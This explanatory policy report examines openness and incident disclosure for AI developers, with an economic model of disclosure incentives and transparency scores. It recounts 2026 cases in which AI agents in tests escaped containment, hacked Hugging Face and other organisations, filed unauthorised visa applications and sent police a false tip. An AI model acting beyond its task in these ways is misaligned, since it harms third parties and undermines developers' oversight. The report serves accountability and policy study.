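# Openness in AI Research and Disclosure of Safety Incidents as a National Policy Goal

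## What openness and incident disclosure mean

Companies that build advanced AI systems know things that outsiders do not about how their models were trained, what the models can do, and which methods make them safer. They also know about failures, such as a model acting outside its instructions during a test. Openness in AI research means making research outputs available outside the organisation that produced them. Incident disclosure means telling someone outside the company that an AI system caused harm or could have caused it. The policy question is whether a government should make both a standing aim for its agencies, or treat them as tools and judge case by case whether a publication or report would help.

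Research openness concerns knowledge that a company chose to produce. Its staff planned the work, know when they have finished it, and can decide in advance how much to publish. Incidents are unwanted failures, and a company may not notice them, which limits what it can disclose. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In July 2026, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic could not disclose this until it detected the tip in late September, and it told the police in early October.

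Test results fall somewhere between research openness and incident disclosure. If a company finds in a laboratory test that its model could help someone build a weapon, it has made a research finding and also learned of a danger, although nothing has happened yet.

### What a company can disclose, and to whom

A company can share its research by releasing papers, code, data, or weights. A paper describes a method and its results. Code means the programs that train or run a model, and data means the text and other material the model learned from. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. A model has "open weights" when its developer publishes them so that anyone can download them and run the model. Companies can also release test results and safety methods. They can release any of these without the others. A reader who has the paper but not the code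 must rebuild the experiment, and someone who downloads the weights can run the model without learning what data it was trained on.

Incident disclosure ranges from a brief notice that something happened to a full reconstruction of the event, including logs and causes. It can cover both events that caused harm and near misses, which caused no harm but easily could have.

The main possible recipients of disclosed information are governments, other developers, outside researchers and the public. A government can investigate or order a remedy. Another developer can look for the same weakness in its own systems. Outside researchers can check a company's claims about itself, and the public can decide whether to trust the product. An incident can also be disclosed to the person or organisation that the AI system affected.

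Companies combine these choices in very different ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) recorded that Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than "ASL-2", a level on the company's scale of safeguards. Anthropic also published regular public reports on how people had misused Claude. The institute found no information on any framework at the company for reporting serious incidents.

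Companies share other information only with each other. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models. Laws usually define them by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and some duties also depend on revenue. A hospital that buys a chatbot is not a frontier developer. The members warn one another about weaknesses and threats through a private channel, described in the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

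In 2026, agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI published a report, allowed an outside investigation and reported the incident to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models.

| Practice | What leaves the company | Who receives it |
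|---|---|---|
| A paper without code or weights | A description of the method and results | Anyone |
| Open weights without training data | The model itself | Anyone |
| Anthropic's ASL-2 commitment | Notice that a model needs stronger safeguards | The US government |
| Anthropic's misuse reports | Cases of malicious use and the company's response | Anyone |
| The Frontier Model Forum's private channel | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Member companies |
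| OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach | A notification, a report, and access for an investigation | The EU's AI Office, the public, and an outside investigator |

Calling an AI company open means little without saying what it releases and to whom. A company that publishes the weights of every model it trains but never tells anyone about an accident might call itself open, and so might one that reports every accident to a regulator but publishes no research.

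### When an event counts as an incident

An incident is ordinarily understood as an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have, but it has proved hard to turn that into a definition a company can apply. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 54 papers, laws and other documents and found no consensus on a definition. Some writers define an incident by its effects, as actual or potential harm. Others define it by its cause, as a failure or error in the system, which excludes harm that a person does on purpose with a system that works as designed. One definition also includes events in which AI brought a benefit.

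Wei and Heim define an incident by its effects and place it on a scale with four stages. A hazard is a condition or capability that enables a system to cause harm. A situation arises when the hazard meets an environment in which harm could follow. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, generally because of circumstances beyond the system's control. A harm event is an event that did cause harm. In their example of a near miss, a model generates a political deepfake for a user, but social media platforms remove it before it spreads. The model's ability to make deepfakes is a hazard, and releasing the model to the public creates a situation.

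Only near misses and harm events are incidents in this scheme. Wei and Heim call hazards and situations "issues". The distinction matters in practice because people can notice an incident through its effects, but they can find an issue that has not yet led to an incident only by looking for it. One way to look is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

Including near misses also greatly increases the number of events. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another medical estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harm events. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same proportions.

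The US government's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines incidents by loss of control rather than by harm. It is a set of ten voluntary practices from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the term US agencies have used for advanced AI since autumn 2026. An "SI control incident" occurs when an AI agent, a system that can act on its own in pursuit of a goal, takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise either the operator's limits on the task or the means of human oversight. It counts even if no outsider is affected. A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

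The agencies call an event a control incident when an AI system is the source of the problem, and a cybersecurity incident when the target is a computer system or the information in it. An event can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's network unprompted. If the agent acts on hidden instructions from an attacker, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not consider that action the primary cause of a control incident.

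Hoefer illustrates the category with another case from Anthropic, which had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Hoefer thinks the case looks a lot like a control incident. Under a definition that depends on harm, it is probably a near miss at most.

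Other definitions count different events as incidents. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that providers write a "national security case" before they release a frontier system to the public, and that any event that weakens a claim in it count as an incident. An outside researcher's discovery could then be an incident even without misbehaviour or damage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers both attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. State law in California, New York and Illinois uses a much narrower category, the "critical safety incident", and Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

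### Sharing, reporting and response

After an incident occurs or a company spots a danger, the information can reach others in several ways. The Frontier Model Forum argued in its May 2026 issue brief that people confuse three activities that serve different purposes.

Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. No particular event triggers it, and all participants both give and receive information. Under the Forum's March 2025 agreement, for example, member companies may exchange information on three subjects: flaws in models, threats from people who want to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that learns of a new jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, can warn the other five, which may use the warning only for safety and security work.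 The Forum's head, Meserole (2026), testified that the Forum also publishes information about capabilities and risks on its website.

Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. The notice goes one way, normally from a company to a government. The law usually requires it, though a company can also report voluntarily. OpenAI's notice to the EU about the Hugging Face breach is an example. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* records that California officials said the same breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, so an event can qualify with one authority and not another. The Frontier Model Forum is not a substitute for such an authority; it stated at a NIST workshop two days after the brief appeared that it has no part in mandatory reporting.

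Incident response is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it. The developer's technical, legal and security teams lead it, often before they understand what happened. Under the practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, a developer whose agent steps outside its task shuts down the activity, preserves and analyses the evidence, and checks and strengthens its containment before letting the agent resume. The agencies list reporting as a separate stage, with its own steps for dealing with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public. A company can therefore respond well without telling anyone. The Forum also warns that a government can receive a report it has no staff to act on.

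Wei and Heim use a similar classification, except that they distinguish sharing and reporting from disclosure, which they define as a release to the public or to affected parties. Sharing is many-to-many, reporting is one-to-one, and disclosure is one-to-many. They also found that the literature uses the three words interchangeably. In the broader everyday sense, incident disclosure also includes a confidential notice to a regulator.

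There is no agreement on how near misses should be disclosed. The Forum says voluntary sharing generally suits them better than formal reporting, since broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from passing on early warnings. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends including them in mandatory reporting. The Forum's members are among the companies that would have to do the extra reporting, which is a reason to treat its preference with some caution but not to dismiss it.

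### Dual-use knowledge and national policy goals

Research is dual-use when people can apply it for both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, a program that finds flaws in software can help an owner repair them or an intruder exploit them. Incident reports can also be dual-use, since attackers can copy a jailbreak from the same detailed account that developers use to fix it. Wei and Heim roughly distinguish safety work, which protects people from AI systems, from security work, which protects AI systems from people. They regard information about safety hazards as critical to learning, but note that spreading information about security weaknesses carries risks. The two kinds of work overlap, since an outsider who gets past a model's safeguards may use the model to hurt someone.

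A national policy goal is an aim, stated in law or national strategy, that agencies must pursue and weigh against other aims. A rule is more specific. It specifies who must act, what triggers the duty and the deadline, and a company that doesn't comply breaks the law. For example, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

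The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan gives an example of an aim in a national strategy. It says that the government should promote the inclusion of AI in existing doctrine and best practice for incident response (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). This placed no duty on companies, but it did create work for NIST, which held a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026, published a report on it in November, and listed an update of its guidelines on cybersecurity incidents as a later task. The wording of an aim still limits what agencies do with it. Wei and Heim read this one as mostly about security incidents, which would exclude many safety failures.

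Some government action fits neither description neatly. In October 2026 the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. But Fischer and Presta, writing at the end of November, found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

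A goal of "more disclosure" would also not specify what the disclosure is for. Wei and Heim identify two main purposes for a reporting system: learning, so that others avoid the same failure, and accountability, so that those responsible for harm face correction or penalties. Few systems achieve both, because a company that expects a fine has less reason to report its own mistakes, and a regulator that promises never to use such reports against the company gives up some of its power to punish.

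## What the AI incidents of 2026 revealed about voluntary disclosure

Most of the AI incidents that became public in 2026 did so because a developer, a victim or a government tester chose to disclose them. Probably no law required the main reports. The cases therefore give a fair idea of how much a government learns, and how soon, when it leaves disclosure mostly to companies.

### The Hugging Face breach

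Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack. On 16 July, it announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not know whose model the agent used, and it was still checking whether the agent had also reached customer data. It had told law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, so they used an open-weight model on their own machines. The company advised other defenders to have one ready.

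At first, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the intrusion, which OpenAI dated to 11–13 July in a later technical report. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and they told Hugging Face that day. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might eventually have traced the attack without help.

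On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models, including one it had not released, had caused the breach during an internal test of their hacking ability. A week later Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem, to which OpenAI contributed, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own statement. Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on OpenAI from security researchers and executives to publish more. In one of the bullet points, OpenAI disclosed for the first time that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. It promised to notify the owners of such services directly, and did not name them in that update.

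The technical report also showed that OpenAI had missed warnings for weeks. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that an internal system had been compromised, which OpenAI later attributed to its agents. The responders shut down and repaired the system, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the intrusion began. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

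The only notice to an outsider in OpenAI's account of those weeks went to a software vendor on 6 July, about a flaw in the vendor's product. Software companies customarily tell vendors about such flaws, and OpenAI did so within about a day. It had no comparable routine for telling anyone that its agents were misbehaving. A reporting system that covered near misses might have brought the June and July events to a regulator before Hugging Face was harmed, if OpenAI's staff had recognised what was happening.

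### Incidents found in old records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 past test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in which a model had entered the systems of a real organisation, the earliest in April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company notified the three organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. It had reached two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

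This sequence is the best evidence from 2026 that voluntary disclosure does some good. One company's admission led a competitor to look for the same problem, and two victims learned of break-ins they might never have discovered. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing and urged other developers to run similar reviews.

The quick search was incomplete, though. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company relied on an AI agent to search the records, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly, and the agent missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found the missed transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, after widening the search to about 481 million transcripts and finding nothing else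 as serious.

Anthropic's explanation changed as well. On 30 July it described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which the model's own aims or reasoning would be at fault. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still mainly blamed poorly controlled test environments from outside suppliers. Readers had little evidence with which to judge these explanations. In July Anthropic promised one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the organisations affected, although it planned to give METR all of them.

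The August post also covered a case that a government evaluator had made public. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, published a report on its own trial of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, but has since stopped doing so. Anthropic published its own analysis 80 days after AISI's report.

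More cases came out in late September. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, lists disclosures by OpenAI and outside researchers that OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including US government sites. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Next Web also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test.

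### The visa applications and the police tip

An Anthropic model filed 20 stray visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. They did no known damage, but the August applications came after Anthropic had announced the July findings and while it was tightening its controls. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. Anthropic's first search had covered only hacking tests. The second was far wider, but Anthropic summarized its results by severity, and a company looking for break-ins can easily overlook a web form that a model should not have submitted.

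Anthropic's model sent Philadelphia police a false tip on 18 July, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). It used the police department's website for unsolved murders and wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The tip does not seem to have diverted police resources, but the police had it for almost three months without knowing that a machine had written it. Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they issued a public statement on 9 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

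Later that day, Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It said that it had briefed the White House and notified every agency involved. It left out the organisations' names and other details because some organisations had asked it to and because it did not want to expose weaknesses in their systems. Those are respectable reasons, but the omissions meant that the public learned about the visa applications from Curi and colleagues, who got the number and the months from a State Department official.

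### How long disclosure took

The table below lists the dates, all in 2026. A dash marks a missing date, and "late September" is treated as 21–30 September in the calculations.

| Case | Event | Detection by the developer | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Public disclosure | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 19 July (alert), 20 July (link to the breach) | 20 July | Law enforcement, by 16 July, from Hugging Face; EU AI Office, — | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | 8 days to the alert, then 1 day to notice |
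| Three Anthropic break-ins | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of three reached by 30 July) | — | 30 July | 12–16 weeks to detect the earliest, then 3 days to notice |
| Fourth Anthropic break-in | January | August | By 9 September | — | 9 September | 6–8 months to detect, then up to 39 days to notice |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | — | — | — | AISI is itself a government body | 4 August (AISI) | — |
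| OpenAI's September cases | — | — | — | — | By 26 September | — |
| Visa applications | May (one), August (19) | Late September | 8 October | State Department, 8 October; White House, by 9 October | 9 October | 4–5 months to detect the first, then 8–17 days to notice |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | City police, 7 October; White House, by 9 October | 9 October | 65–74 days to detect, then 7–16 days to notice |

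In every case with enough dates to compare, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Notice reached the Philadelphia police after 81 days, and Anthropic could have shortened that by at most 16 days if it had called them as soon as it found the tip. A deadline that starts at detection would therefore leave most of the delay in place, and regular searches of test records would have reduced it more.

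Critics mostly objected to the total wait. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reported the police complaint that Anthropic had taken months to inform them. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, in a statement that Curi and colleagues printed in full, warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" and told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the public and the organisations involved. The complaint is strongest for the week or two after discovery, since the company had notified its July victims within three days.

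The companies responded with both admissions and new controls. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in September that its review had "not been as fast as we would have liked", according to Mills. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic switched off some live web access in its tests and added oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

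### What outsiders could not find out

Soon after OpenAI's first statement, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) listed what the public still did not know about the Hugging Face breach. Some of its questions, taken from the researcher Stephen Casper, concerned how alarmed people should be: how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the prompts and incentives pushed the models towards this behaviour, how much effort it took to stop them, and how far their safeguards differed from those of public models.

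Other questions dealt with OpenAI's conduct. Arnold and Llerena asked how the company had detected and contained the breach and how long each step took, whether it had properly secured the test environment, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how quickly it had alerted those affected. They also asked whether any harm was continuing, when and with what protections OpenAI would restart its tests, and what it was still unsure of.

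OpenAI's technical report answered many of these questions. It gave the dates of detection and notice, described the earlier warnings, and stated that the models had run without the safeguards and review systems of OpenAI's public products. It also recorded that OpenAI believed it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, then found another version on 29 July. OpenAI said it would decide on restarts workload by workload, under tighter restrictions. It is harder to tell from a chronology how likely such behaviour is in ordinary use. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their own findings.

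So patience and public pressure produced a detailed account of one incident, but OpenAI chose when to publish it, what to include and which outsiders to give access. In the other cases, the developer or the victim made the same choices. Hugging Face published 23 pages about an attack on itself, while the organisations in Anthropic's October report preferred to stay anonymous. Victims also could not be relied on to disclose incidents that developers did not, because among the affected parties whose accounts are public, only Hugging Face is known to have discovered by itself that an AI agent was responsible.

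The public cases are also a small and perhaps unrepresentative share of all incidents. Mills reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. That figure includes failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the episodes are not known to have harmed anyone. But many had not become public, so outsiders could not tell which were serious. They also could not tell whether a developer with no published incidents had avoided them, had failed to look for them, or had not disclosed them.

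Arnold and Llerena point out that, under a voluntary system, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Consistent with this, Anthropic searched its own records in October, reported what it found, and received a public warning from the White House within a day or so. A company that had never searched would have had nothing to report, and so would not have drawn scrutiny in this way.

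## Why companies disclose less than others need

When a company learns a safety lesson from a failure, it can make its own systems safer without telling anyone. If it publishes the lesson, staff have to write it up, lawyers have to check it, customers may leave, and people harmed by the failure may sue. Other developers can then use the lesson for almost nothing, without paying the company. Economists call this kind of benefit a positive externality, and they expect companies to produce too little of whatever creates it. The central argument for a disclosure policy applies that reasoning to safety. An honest, well-run company may still keep quiet about a failure when disclosing it would do far more good than harm.

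The threat of lawsuits is probably a major deterrent to disclosure. In 2018 Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, hoping that companies and governments would contribute their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he concedes that they have not done so in the way he hoped, and he blames tort law, under which injured people claim damages. A claimant must prove harm, and a company's frank account of what went wrong could supply the proof. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 other suits awaited the outcome.

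Courts can also order companies to hand over internal records, so the legal risk starts when an engineer writes down what went wrong, before anyone discusses publication. McGregor observes that many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without the label of "harm". A company that fears its own records also has a reason not to search them. Nothing public shows that this fear delayed the discoveries of 2026, but it would tend to cause such delays.

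### A simple model of disclosure

Suppose one of six developers has learned a safety lesson. The table gives each gain and cost a symbol and a value invented to illustrate the argument.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of developers, including the discloser | 6 |
| b | Gain to the discloser, such as a better reputation | 2 |
| c | Cost to the discloser | 10 |
| s | Gain to each other developer | 4 |
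| p | Gain to the public | 5 |
| h | Harm from people who misuse the information | 3 |

The company weighs only its own gain and cost, so it discloses if b > c. Disclosure is worthwhile for the world if

b + (N − 1)s + p > c + h.

With these values, the company would lose 8 by disclosing (2 − 10), so it stays silent. If it disclosed, the other five developers would gain 20 between them, the public would gain 5, and the harm from misuse would be 3. The world would gain 14 overall (2 + 20 + 5 − 10 − 3).

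The result depends heavily on how useful the lesson is to others. If each of the other developers gained only 1, perhaps because the flaw was specific to one company's software, disclosure would leave the world 1 worse off. Disclosure breaks even when s is 1.2. Misuse could also reverse the result, but only if h exceeded 17 with the other values unchanged.

Part of c is a transfer rather than a loss to society. Compensation moves money from the company to the people it harmed, whereas legal fees and engineers' time use up resources. If 6 of the company's cost of 10 were compensation, the cost to society would be 4 and the world would gain 20 from disclosure. The company would still lose 8, so it would not disclose. Sales that move to a competitor are also partly a transfer.

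Companies could in principle solve the problem by trading lessons. If all six developers had a lesson of this kind and disclosed it, each would lose 8 from its own disclosure and gain 20 from the others', for a net gain of 12. But a company that read the other five lessons and kept its own secret would gain the full 20. Each therefore has a reason to hold back, and a rule requiring all six to disclose could leave each better off than if none did. Real companies differ more than the six in this example, and one with many failures to report and little to learn from the others might lose under such a rule.

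The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement is an attempt at this kind of trade. In February 2026, the Forum announced that its members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Forum did not say which companies had shared or what kinds of incident were involved, so outsiders cannot tell whether some members mostly receive information and share little.

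### National and global benefits

The governments that make disclosure policy may care mainly about their own countries. Suppose only two of the other five developers are domestic, and all the public benefit and all the misuse occur at home. If the government ignores gains abroad, the nation gains 2 from disclosure (2 + 8 + 5 − 10 − 3), compared with 14 for the world.

A government may also see the three foreign developers as rivals. If it counts each unit they gain as half a unit lost, their 12 units subtract 6 from the nation's gain of 2, leaving a net loss of 4. In general, the nation gains 2 + 12w, where w is the value the government places on one unit gained by a foreign developer. The nation has a net loss if the government counts each unit gained abroad as more than one-sixth of a unit lost.

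Even a government with no interest in foreigners' welfare has reasons to set w above zero. AI agents act over the internet, so a foreign developer's failure can harm people at home. If that made each unit gained abroad worth a quarter of a unit to the nation, the nation would gain 5. The right value of w probably varies by lesson. A way to keep agents inside a test environment mainly prevents accidents, while a method that also makes models more capable could help a rival compete.

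The number of domestic developers also matters. By the same calculation, with w at zero, a country with a single developer would lose 6 when that company disclosed, although its developer would gain 4 each time a foreign company did. Such a country would want every company but its own to disclose. If many governments reason this way, they face the same problem as the companies.

Potential harm to the country is a reason against publishing a lesson openly. It is a weaker reason against reporting the lesson confidentially to the government or to domestic developers, because foreign rivals would not see the report. A confidential report would also probably harm the company less than open publication.

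### Evidence for future policy

Disclosure also helps governments make policy, which would justify it even if other developers learned nothing from it. A government deciding whether to require stricter test environments needs to know how often agents escape from them, and even a simple count would help. Wei and Heim list other uses for incident information, including checking whether safety measures work and estimating risks for insurance.

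In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked academics to advise the state on governing advanced AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), found "systemic opacity" in important areas of the industry and recommended policies that generate evidence. Companies would publish information about their AI systems, and a reporting system would collect accounts of harm after release. Existing regulators could then act on the reports or find gaps in their powers. Bommasani and colleagues argued that governments should not wait for proof of harm, and they also counted simulations and the history of other technologies as evidence.

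The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, developed the argument in a report on how to carry out California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act early, or leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. Disclosure requirements let governments act early while learning what else to do. They constrain companies less than a ban on certain models would, and the evidence they produce can improve later rules.

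This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it only eases the dilemma. The evidence comes from the companies that later rules might restrain, so a government needs some way to verify it. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say California must still ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents, and some critics expect mandatory reports to contain little useful information. The two reports also provide less independent support for each other than they seem to, because several people worked on both. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the California report and has since joined Anthropic.

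Without companies' help, governments have to rely on what becomes public in other ways. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The 55% increase could reflect more failures, wider use of AI or more press attention, and the totals alone cannot separate these causes. Wei and Heim write that independent databases often lack the details people need to learn from an incident, and that most of this database's top contributors are civil society groups rather than developers.

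### What companies disclose when they can choose

If this account of companies' incentives is right, we would expect them to publish more when it helps them than when it mainly helps others or exposes them to legal claims. The most detailed test is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release.

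Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. For the other six, the researchers searched public sources with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. On average, companies satisfied 15% of the indicators on the properties of their training data, 25% of those on how people use their models, and 69% of those on their acceptable use policies.

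Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four tested their models for risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could invite lawsuits. They also link secrecy about training data to copyright litigation. All 13 companies published their terms of use, which can help a developer defend itself in court. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model, which outsiders need to know to judge whether its scores were inflated.

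This is roughly what one would expect from the incentives, but it does not prove that they are the cause. Risks may be harder to test than capabilities, so some companies may have run no tests and had no results to withhold.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop is a poor measure of how much secrecy has grown, because the researchers made the criteria stricter, replaced more than half of the indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and added companies they had not scored before. A clearer sign of decline is that the number of companies willing to submit reports fell from 14 to seven, even though the researchers approached more of them. Another is that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer with one of the highest scores, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

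Few of the 100 indicators concern incidents. The most closely related group, on monitoring after release, has seven indicators, including whether a company has protocols for disclosing security and misuse incidents, whether it coordinates with governments, and whether it protects outside researchers from legal action. Companies satisfied 43% of these seven on average.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies by expert judgement instead of a checklist. For its July 2026 index, it gathered public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies against absolute standards, each covering only the subjects they knew. They could weight the 37 indicators as they saw fit.

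| Company | Monitoring indicators satisfied, 2025 (Wan and colleagues) | Information-sharing grade, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 57% | B+ |
| OpenAI | 71% | B− |
| Google | 43% | B− |
| Meta | 29% | D+ |
| Alibaba | 0% | D |
| xAI | 0% | D |
| DeepSeek | 0% | D− |
| Mistral | 43% | D− |

The two columns measure different things, which helps explain why OpenAI leads one and Anthropic the other. The institute bases its information-sharing grade on ten indicators, only one of which covers reporting serious incidents. Others cover whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe. A company could therefore lose marks for its opinions. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and that poor transparency can be hard to distinguish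 from poor practice.

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. By June 2026 Anthropic had one, which set out how it would identify incidents, assemble a response team and report to authorities by the legal deadlines. Anthropic wrote the framework to comply with California and EU law, so it is better evidence of what legal duties can achieve than of voluntary openness.

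The 2026 survey asked whether companies had a written policy to notify outside authorities if tests showed that a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk, even if it would never release the model. OpenAI answered that it had no such policy. Google DeepMind pointed to its safety framework, which says it "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A company without a policy can still choose to tell someone, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, but governments cannot count on it to do so.

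### Whether reputation is reward enough

Critics of disclosure rules can reply that companies already gain customers and a better reputation by being candid, so b is larger than the argument assumes. IBM's results give them some support. The company satisfied every indicator on the resources used to build its model, and it was the only one to disclose its licensed data sources. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers do. Stanford CRFM, the university centre that runs the index, reports on its website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, that the four business-focused companies averaged about five times as many points on the resource indicators as the other nine.

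Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes how much companies disclose mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. Pressures that all companies share can't easily explain why IBM scored 95 for transparency and Meta 31.

However, incentives can differ between companies. IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, so it may have had fewer expensive secrets to protect than a frontier developer. Wan and colleagues found that the developers whose models are thought to use the most computing power were the most secretive about it. Having business customers does not guarantee openness either. Amazon, the fourth business-focused company, scored 39, and one company that declined to take part said this type of transparency was not appropriate for businesses like its own.

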